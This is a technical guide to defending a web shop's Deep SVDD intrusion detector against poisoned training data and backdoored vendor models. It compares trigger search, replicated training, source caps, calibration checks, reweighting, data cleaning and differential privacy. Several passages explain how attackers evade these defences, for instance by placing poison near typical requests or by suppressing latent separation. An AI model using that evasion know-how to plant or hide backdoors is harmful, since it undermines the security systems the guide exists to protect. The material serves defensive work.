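Comparing the detectors on individual requests is more informative than comparing their averages. The shop should look for attacks that all its reference detectors score highly and the vendor's detector accepts. This can reveal a backdoor only if the test requests contain the trigger, which is unlikely unless the shop searches for it.

### Searching for a trigger

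*DeBackdoor* (2025) covers customers who have one finished model and little data. It turns a general description of possible attacks into trigger templates, then searches for the trigger with the highest attack success rate. The shop could list headers, parameters and request orders that an attacker might use, add them to recorded attacks, and search for a combination that makes the detector accept many different attacks.

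Backdoor detection methods built for other networks need adapting for Deep SVDD. Neural Cleanse, a method for classifiers, looks for a class that inputs can reach through an unusually small change compared with the other classes. Deep SVDD has only one target region, so it offers no such comparison. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023) doesn't need classes because it searches for a pattern that gives clean samples very similar embeddings. But Deep SVDD already gives normal samples similar embeddings, so a search that starts from customers' requests would succeed even on a clean detector. The search has to start from attacks or noise and look for a small change that moves them all near c.

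The shop should run the same search on its reference detectors, because a clean model can have such weaknesses too. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, calls these weaknesses "natural" trojans. They arise when a network learns a false shortcut from its data. A trigger that works only on the vendor's model is much stronger evidence of tampering than one that works on every model.

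Reese and colleagues call trigger search arguably the programme's most successful approach. Analysing the weights directly is faster and works best on small models, but it requires a reference set of other models. A Deep SVDD network for web requests is small enough for the shop to train many clean and deliberately backdoored examples, but the results might not carry over to a different backdoor. In a test on small networks that detect malicious Android apps, the best existing method separated backdoored from clean models with an AUC of 0.87 overall, but only 0.62 against one way of choosing triggers. Methods also transferred poorly between kinds of data, and most of the evidence comes from classifiers.

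A vendor can also weaken the signs that these methods detect. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025), Jia, Wyllie and colleagues lowered the learning rate on backdoored data to a hundredth of the normal rate, and Neural Cleanse then missed half of the backdoored models.

### Looking for clusters of embeddings

Poisoned samples often form a separate group in a network's embeddings. To look for one by clustering, the auditor needs the data that the vendor trained on, but Jia and colleagues point out that a malicious vendor can hand over a clean set instead. Clustering is therefore more useful when the shop suspects its own archive or a data supplier.

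A cluster alone does not prove a backdoor, because k-means set to find two clusters splits even clean data in two. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026) therefore flags a cluster only if it holds less than 35% of its class. This rule can fail for classifiers. If a class makes up 10% of a dataset and the attacker adds poison equal to another 10%, half of that class is poison, which is above the limit. In one-class data, a 10% share of the dataset is also 10% of the class, so the poison would fall well below the limit, provided the clusters match the poison.

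An attacker can also prevent the poison from separating. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) confirms that many existing attacks produce this separation, then presents attacks designed to suppress it. Cheng and Yuan's added goals have a similar effect, because they pull the variants towards the normal centre. In their plots for BGL, the backdoored model placed altered sequences near that centre, while the clean model placed them far away. The shop should therefore compute the embeddings with a reference detector rather than the vendor's network. It should also search the raw data for near-copies, since 200 sequences that share 34 of their 40 entries are easy to spot without any network.

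### Repeating the training

Another way to check a training provider is to have other providers do the same work. Jia and colleagues divide training into short parts and give some of these parts to several providers, who all start from the same weights. Honest providers should return similar models, and a model from a provider who is also training a backdoor should differ from them. With eight honest and eight malicious providers, the method identified 99.6% of the malicious ones. It assumes that malicious providers do not collude and that each uses a different backdoor.

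The extra work depends on how much of the training the shop repeats. One of their examples has 45 parts. Repeating nine of them with two extra providers adds 40% to the training work and gives a 20% chance of checking any particular part. A vendor who tampers with only one part would therefore usually go undetected, although later training may erase a backdoor that the vendor doesn't reinforce. Their preferred measure of similarity relies on class labels, so for Deep SVDD the shop would have to compare embeddings or scores on the same requests instead. *Lie Detector* (2025) needs only finished models, and looks for backdoors by checking for inconsistencies between two models that different providers trained independently.

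No audit of a finished model can rule out every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) shows that a malicious trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in a classifier. In one construction, the trainer follows the training algorithm faithfully on the customer's data and tampers only with the random numbers. A customer who has the training repeated should therefore choose the random seed and starting weights.

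*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a more encouraging result for backdoors that enter only through the labels of poisoned data. Training that installs such a backdoor is also a way of learning the rule that activates it, so a defender with the model and as many labelled trigger examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule. The shop is unlikely to have those examples before an attack, and the proof does not cover a vendor who edits the weights or manipulates the randomness.

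If an audit finds a backdoor, the shop should replace the network rather than try to repair it. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem because defenders cannot be certain that nothing remains. It is safer to discard the vendor's weights, including any pretrained encoder, and retrain from scratch on data the shop trusts. For a network this small, that may take less work than the audit. Retraining removes whatever the vendor added to the objective or the weights, but any poison in the shop's own log will affect the new detector too.

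## Protecting the training data and the threshold

The easiest way to protect against poisoned data in the shop's own log is to limit, before training, how much of the training data any one source can supply.

### Limiting each source's share

Suppose the shop trains on at most 100 requests a day from any one internet address. An attacker who sends 10,000 a day from one address then supplies about 0.01% of the training data instead of 1%. The detector still scores every request, because the cap applies only to training.

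The attacker can respond by using more addresses. In the linear example, the detector accepted the attack at a poison share of 3%. That takes about 31,000 requests a day, or 310 addresses under this cap, which an attacker can rent cheaply. A cap per paying customer account is much harder to get around. Either cap has a drawback, because many real customers may share one office or mobile address, and the detector then gets too little of their traffic and may raise more false alarms on it.

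A cap also does little when a few copies are enough, as with features that customers never use. The shop can drop every feature that fewer than, say, 100 different accounts have used, so that the network never receives it and poison can't change its weight. A separate rule can then flag requests that contain a dropped feature.

Kloft and Laskov consider a limit on the attacker's share of traffic insufficient protection because it is passive. It makes an attack take more effort but doesn't reveal one in progress.

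The shop should also record where each request came from, when it arrived, which machine collected it and which training runs used it. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* lists ways attack records can end up in a "normal" archive by accident, including missing labels, misaligned attack times and careless merging of exported files. With a record of origins, the shop can trace such mistakes and, after a break-in, delete everything the intruder sent and retrain.

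The shop can later subtract one attacker's contribution from the centre only if it has kept the samples. The average-out update rule makes this impossible because it stores only the current centre. Oldest-out keeps the samples in its window, and once the attacker stops sending poisoned samples, the existing ones drop out as new ones arrive.

To detect edits by someone with write access, the shop can compute a cryptographic hash of each day's log, which is a short fingerprint of its contents, and store it on a separate system. If anyone edits the log later, its new hash won't match the stored one. This check can't detect poisoned data that was already in the log when the shop computed the first hash.

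### Checking each update before using it

Kloft and Laskov propose caching new training data and letting the detector learn from it only once there is enough to estimate the false-positive rate reliably, for instance after 24 hours. If the rate exceeds their 0.5% limit, the system returns to a safe earlier state and temporarily stops updating. The limit has to be low enough to stop an attack without keeping updates switched off almost permanently.

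For Deep SVDD, the shop can apply the same idea to its weekly retraining:

1. Set aside a calibration set of trusted normal requests, on a system that the log database's users can't write to.
2. Keep the current detector running and train a candidate on the new data.
3. Score the calibration set with the candidate and count false positives at the old threshold.
4. Score the recorded attacks and count how many the candidate misses at a refitted threshold.
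5. Deploy the candidate if both counts are acceptable. Otherwise keep the current detector and inspect the new data.

The third step makes sense only if both networks score on the same scale. The shop should therefore use the same centre, trusted starting weights and training schedule each time. It should also retrain several times on trusted data to learn how much the false-positive rate varies without poison.

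If the threshold gives a false-positive rate of 0.01% and the calibration set holds 100,000 requests, the shop expects about ten false positives. If it updates weekly and rejects any candidate with more than 20 false positives, chance alone would cause a rejection about once in 12 years. Variation between networks would make these rejections more frequent, so the practical limit may have to be higher.

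The calibration set is a safer basis for stopping updates than the number of live alarms. Kloft and Laskov describe a "red herring" attack, in which someone sends junk to cause false alarms. If live alarms could stop the updates, anyone could use this attack to freeze the detector.

This check would catch the poison early in the linear example, but it could miss the version in which customers' punctuation varied less and the false-positive rate hardly rose. The recorded attacks may reveal that version, but only if one of them resembles the attack the poison is meant to let through.

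Setting the threshold on clean data does not fix a model trained on contaminated data either. In the water-treatment tests, contamination ruined local outlier factor even though its threshold came from clean labelled data.

The shop can also stop an attacker from moving the boundary a little further every week. If it filters new data with one fixed detector trained on trusted data, and always restarts training from the same weights, the filter's boundary doesn't move. In the linear example at ε = 3%, the attack's score would stay at about 3.01, far above the threshold, however long the attack lasted.

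### When normal behaviour changes

A fixed filter and a stop rule also block legitimate change. After a site redesign, customers send requests unlike those the old detector was trained on, so the filter keeps many of them out of the training data. A candidate trained on the new traffic may also reject the old-style requests in the calibration set. The candidate then fails the false-positive check, as it would during an attack, and updates stop even though the shop needs a detector that fits the new traffic.

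Before a planned redesign launches, the shop can prepare new calibration data by having staff and automated browsers use the new site. A candidate that fails on the old calibration set, passes on the new one and still catches the recorded attacks probably reflects the redesign. The shop should then replace the fixed filter with a detector trained on the new trusted data. It shouldn't refresh the filter or the detector from the general log, because a shift in normal traffic can make an attack much easier, as it did in the centroid calculation.

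A person needs to decide whether to update the detector after an unplanned change, such as a sudden rush of customers from another country. But until someone approves an update, the old detector keeps raising false alarms on the new customers.

### Reweighting suspicious samples

These controls still let some poison through. The next group of protections tries to find it in the training data from the way a model scores each sample. Kim and colleagues do this by repeatedly training a detector and reducing the weight of samples with high scores. Their method works as follows with the one-class objective:

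1. Give every sample a weight of 1 and train Deep SVDD as usual.
2. Score every training sample and find the lowest score, the median M and the highest score.
3. Give a sample with score s the new weight w = 1/(1 + exp(g(s − M))). The steepness g is 4 divided by the distance from M to the lowest or the highest score, whichever is closer.
4. Train again, multiplying each sample's squared distance by its weight.
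5. Repeat for up to 15 rounds on tables or 10 on images. Keep the model from the round in which the fewest samples crossed between the lower and upper halves of the ranking.

The five requests from earlier had scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 4.0. The median is 0.3 and the lowest score is 0.2 below it, so g = 4/0.2 = 20. The new weights are 0.98, 0.88, 0.50, 0.02 and practically zero. The request at 4.0 no longer affects training, but the one at 0.5 barely does either, and it may well come from a customer. Even in clean data, every sample above the median gets a weight below one half, so the network learns little from unusual customers.

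The table shows the mean AUCs for Deep SVDD. The last column gives the best round, which a builder can identify only with labelled anomalies.

| Dataset | Contamination | Ordinary training | Reweighted | Best round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 31.6% | 68.2% | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Arrhythmia | 14.6% | 74.7% | 80.0% | 82.8% |
| Cardio | 9.6% | 64.5% | 85.3% | 88.1% |
| Thyroid | 2.5% | 78.3% | 86.7% | 91.7% |
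| Satimage-2 | 1.2% | 86.7% | 97.6% | 99.1% |
| MNIST | 10% | 82.4% | 83.1% | 85.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 73.6% | 74.4% | 79.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5% | 74.6% | 73.6% | 83.9% |

The gains are large on the five tabular datasets and close to zero on images. Choosing the right round is a weak point. The stopping rule achieved on average 58.7% of the improvement available at the best round, across all datasets and detectors tested. The method also needs up to 15 training runs instead of one.

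Reweighting can also defeat some deliberate poison. In the linear example with 3% poison, the attack scores 0.203 after the first round, about 14 times the median, so its weight drops to almost zero. After the second round it scores about 1.1, far above the refitted threshold of about 0.12, and the detector catches it again. But if the attacker supplies about 10% of the data, the attack's score falls to the median in the first round. Reweighting then no longer removes the poison, because it keeps half its weight, about the same as an average customer's request.

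### Cleaning the data before training

Masakuna and colleagues remove suspicious samples once, before training the detector, with a method called Bopeto. It trains an autoencoder for only ten iterations and, after each one, measures the cosine similarity between every sample and its reconstruction. This similarity depends on the vectors' directions but not their lengths. To measure how erratically each sample's similarity changes, Bopeto calculates the standard deviation of the changes between consecutive iterations. An isolation forest then identifies unusual standard deviations, and the method deletes the samples that have them.

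The idea is that an autoencoder's reconstructions of common samples soon stabilise, while those of rare ones keep fluctuating. The builder doesn't have to know the contamination level and can train any detector on the cleaned data. Cleaning took about ten minutes per dataset, compared with about 40 for training the detectors.

Cleaning also helped more than Kim and colleagues' reweighting in most of the paper's comparisons, and using both worked better than reweighting alone. The image results are harder to trust because the paper reports the gain for its SVDD detector on CIFAR-10 as 0.01 in one table and 0.22 in another.

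The method kept at least 90% of normal samples, but it deletes some even when the data is uncontaminated. If it deletes 5% of the shop's customer requests from the training data, they will mostly be the unusual ones, and the detector may raise more false alarms on similar requests. The method also performs poorly once contamination exceeds about 23%.

An isolation forest may detect repeated poison less reliably than varied contamination. Identical copies of an attack all have the same standard deviation, and thousands of equal values can form a dense group that it scores as normal. The shop should therefore search for near-identical requests separately.

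Latent outlier exposure, the 2022 method from the earlier three-cluster example, infers during training which samples are anomalies and limits their effect on the objective. Masakuna and colleagues point out that the method needs careful tuning and an estimate of the contamination level. The shop has no such estimate when it faces an attacker, because the attacker chooses how much poison to send.

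### Why removing high scores misses careful poison

Cleaning and reweighting both rely on the poison looking unusual. An attacker who knows this can place it among the customers.

In the linear example, poison that had to pass the current detector worked best at 1.27 times the typical request length. Its score there equals the threshold, so about 1% of customer requests score higher. Deleting the top 1% of scores would remove those requests and leave the poison in place. If the shop instead deletes everything that scores as high as the most extreme 5% of customer requests, it loses one customer request in 20, while the attacker can shorten the poison to 1.21 times the typical length and lose only a little influence.

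The same happens with a centroid detector. Suppose cleaning removes every sample more than 0.8 radii from the centre. The attacker then places each sample at 0.8 radii and needs about 25% more of them. The real increase is smaller because cleaning also removes genuine requests on the side opposite the attacker's samples, which were limiting how far the centre moved.

Using several models doesn't by itself protect the training data. Kloft and Laskov discuss an earlier method that trains small models on different parts of the data and rejects samples that some of them flag as anomalous. An attacker who knows these models can craft samples that all of them accept.

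### Adding a few labelled anomalies

Labelled attacks give the network a reason to keep certain inputs away from the centre, even when poison pulls them in. Deep SAD and IMD-AD both use them. Wu, Zhao and Tian (2022), in *Understanding and Mitigating Data Contamination in Deep Anomaly Detection*, propose a simpler rule called contradicting training. It minimises

(loss on the unlabelled data) − λ · (loss on the labelled anomalies),

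where λ here sets how strongly the labelled anomalies count.

They justify this with an approximation for small training steps. Training on a sample lowers the anomaly score of any input whose gradients point in a similar direction, and subtracting a labelled anomaly's loss raises the scores of such inputs. The protection therefore extends only to attacks whose gradients are similar to those of the labelled ones. If a labelled attack is similar to customers' requests in this way, training raises the scores of those requests too.

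Wu and colleagues tested the rule on autoencoders and sequence models, measuring the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% for a perfect ranking. With 100 anomalies hidden among 2,500 normal heart recordings, 20 labelled anomalies raised the area from 86.7% to 98.0%. With 200 hidden among 5,000 recordings of human movement, 20 labelled anomalies raised it from 81.7% to 96.9%. Deep SAD reached 88.4% on the heart recordings and 33.0% on the movement recordings, but the researchers gave its labelled term the same large weight as in their own method, and that weight may not suit Deep SAD.

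This rule is risky with Deep SVDD because it subtracts the squared distance, which made training diverge in the Deep SAD experiments. In the linear example, suppose the log holds 970,000 customer requests and 30,000 copies of the attack, and the shop has one labelled copy. A weight of 30,000 on the labelled copy cancels the poison exactly. Above a weight of about 39,000, the loss has no minimum, and training keeps pushing the attack away while customers' scores get worse. The shop doesn't know how much poison there is, so it can't tell where the narrow range between these two weights lies. Deep SAD's inverse penalty avoids the problem.

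If the shop already has a copy of the attack, it should also search the log for similar requests and delete them. This removes the poison without changing the loss.

### Training with differential privacy

Another approach limits every sample's influence without trying to identify the bad ones. *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy* (Du, Jia and Song, 2019) uses differential privacy, a technique designed to prevent anyone from inferring from a trained model whether a particular person's record was in its data. Each training step shortens any sample's gradient that exceeds a fixed length, then adds Gaussian noise to the sum of the gradients before updating the weights.

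Clipping shortens large gradients, which limits the otherwise unlimited pull of distant samples under the one-class objective. For the five embeddings, capping each pull at that of the second farthest request reduces the farthest request's share of the total from about 50% to 26%. An attacker can then no longer use a few very extreme requests in place of thousands of poisoned ones.

Du and colleagues tested the technique on autoencoders, not Deep SVDD. They trained on handwritten digits contaminated with images of letters, then measured how well the model separated new letters from new digits. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve. The noise level is the standard deviation of the noise, in multiples of the clipping length.

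| Training | 0.1% letters | 0.5% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.8% | 98.8% | 88.2% | 68.1% |
| Clipping only | 99.8% | 99.7% | 87.9% | 74.7% |
| Noise level 1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 96.9% | 80.1% |
| Noise level 5 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 98.0% | 95.4% |
| Noise level 10 | 97.8% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 97.5% |
| Noise level 50 | 92.1% | 90.8% | 91.6% | 90.3% |

Noise helps most when contamination is high. When 10% of the data was letters, a noise level of 5 raised the result by 27 points, and it lowered the result by only 0.3 points when the data was almost clean. At a noise level of 50, the model no longer trained properly. A builder who doesn't know the contamination level would have to choose the noise level without labelled anomalies to test it on.

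The letters are varied, but an attacker can repeat one request thousands of times. Random noise tends to cancel out over many training steps, while identical copies always pull the network in the same direction. The technique may therefore protect less against this kind of poisoning than the table suggests. Deep SVDD networks that use batch normalisation would also need a different design, because batch normalisation makes each sample's gradient depend on the rest of the batch.

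### Guarantees against any poison

Differential privacy also comes with a mathematical guarantee. Take two training sets that differ in one record. For any possible outcome, such as "the detector accepts this attack", the probability after training on one set is at most eᵇ times the probability after training on the other, plus a small constant δ. Smaller values of the privacy bound b require more noise. (The literature calls this bound ε, which here stands for the poison share.)

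*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses differential privacy to obtain guarantees against backdoors. A basic guarantee for Deep SVDD follows from the definition of differential privacy. Suppose b is 1, δ is negligible, and a detector trained on clean data would accept the attack in 1% of training runs. Each poisoned record can multiply that probability by at most e ≈ 2.72. With three poisoned records the probability is at most 20%, but with five the bound exceeds 100% and is no longer useful. To cover 10,000 poisoned requests, b would have to be below 0.0005, which probably requires more noise than the network can tolerate.

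Du and colleagues prove a related lower bound on the gap between a model's average loss on outliers and on normal data. The bound contains the same exponential in the number of outliers. With losses scaled to between 0 and 1, it becomes uninformative when b times the number of outliers exceeds about 0.4. The theorem explains why more contamination calls for more noise, but it gives the shop no usable guarantee against thousands of poisoned requests.

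The shop can get a stronger guarantee by splitting its data by source. It assigns every customer account to one of 101 groups, trains a separate detector on each group and raises an alarm when at least 51 detectors flag a request. One account can influence only one detector. If 90 detectors would flag an attack after clean training, the attacker must change the decisions of at least 40 to avoid the alarm. That takes at least 40 accounts, however many requests each one sends.

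For this guarantee, the shop has to train and run 101 networks, each of which learns from about 1% of the data and may be less accurate. Anything the detectors share, such as feature rescaling, pretrained weights or threshold data, must come from trusted data. The guarantee fails against someone with write access, who can poison every group. Forty accounts may also cost an attacker little if registration is free.

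### Choosing protections for each level of access

| Protection | Append access | Write access | Training control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on each source | Raises the cost, but many accounts can get around it | Weak, because the attacker can forge sources | None |
| Records of origin and daily hashes | Help the shop trace and delete poison | Reveal later edits if the hashes are out of reach | None |
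| Trusted calibration set and stop rule | Catch poison that disturbs normal scores | The same, if the set is out of reach | Catch a bad threshold, but not a backdoor |
| Reweighting or cleaning | Removes poison that still looks unusual | The same | None, because the trainer can skip it |
| Labelled anomalies | Protect against similar attacks | The same, if the labels are out of reach | Useful only for testing the finished model |
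| Private training | Limits the influence of a few records | The same | None, because the trainer can skip it |
| Voting by groups of sources | Guarantees safety up to a number of accounts | None, because the attacker can reach every group | None |
| Retraining in-house on trusted data | Removes poison that the trusted data excludes | The same | Removes the vendor's changes |

Most builders should start with the first three rows, which take little effort and don't change how the network learns. Reweighting, cleaning and private training are worth adding only if they help in a contamination test on the shop's own data. That test should include both repeated copies of one attack and a random mixture.
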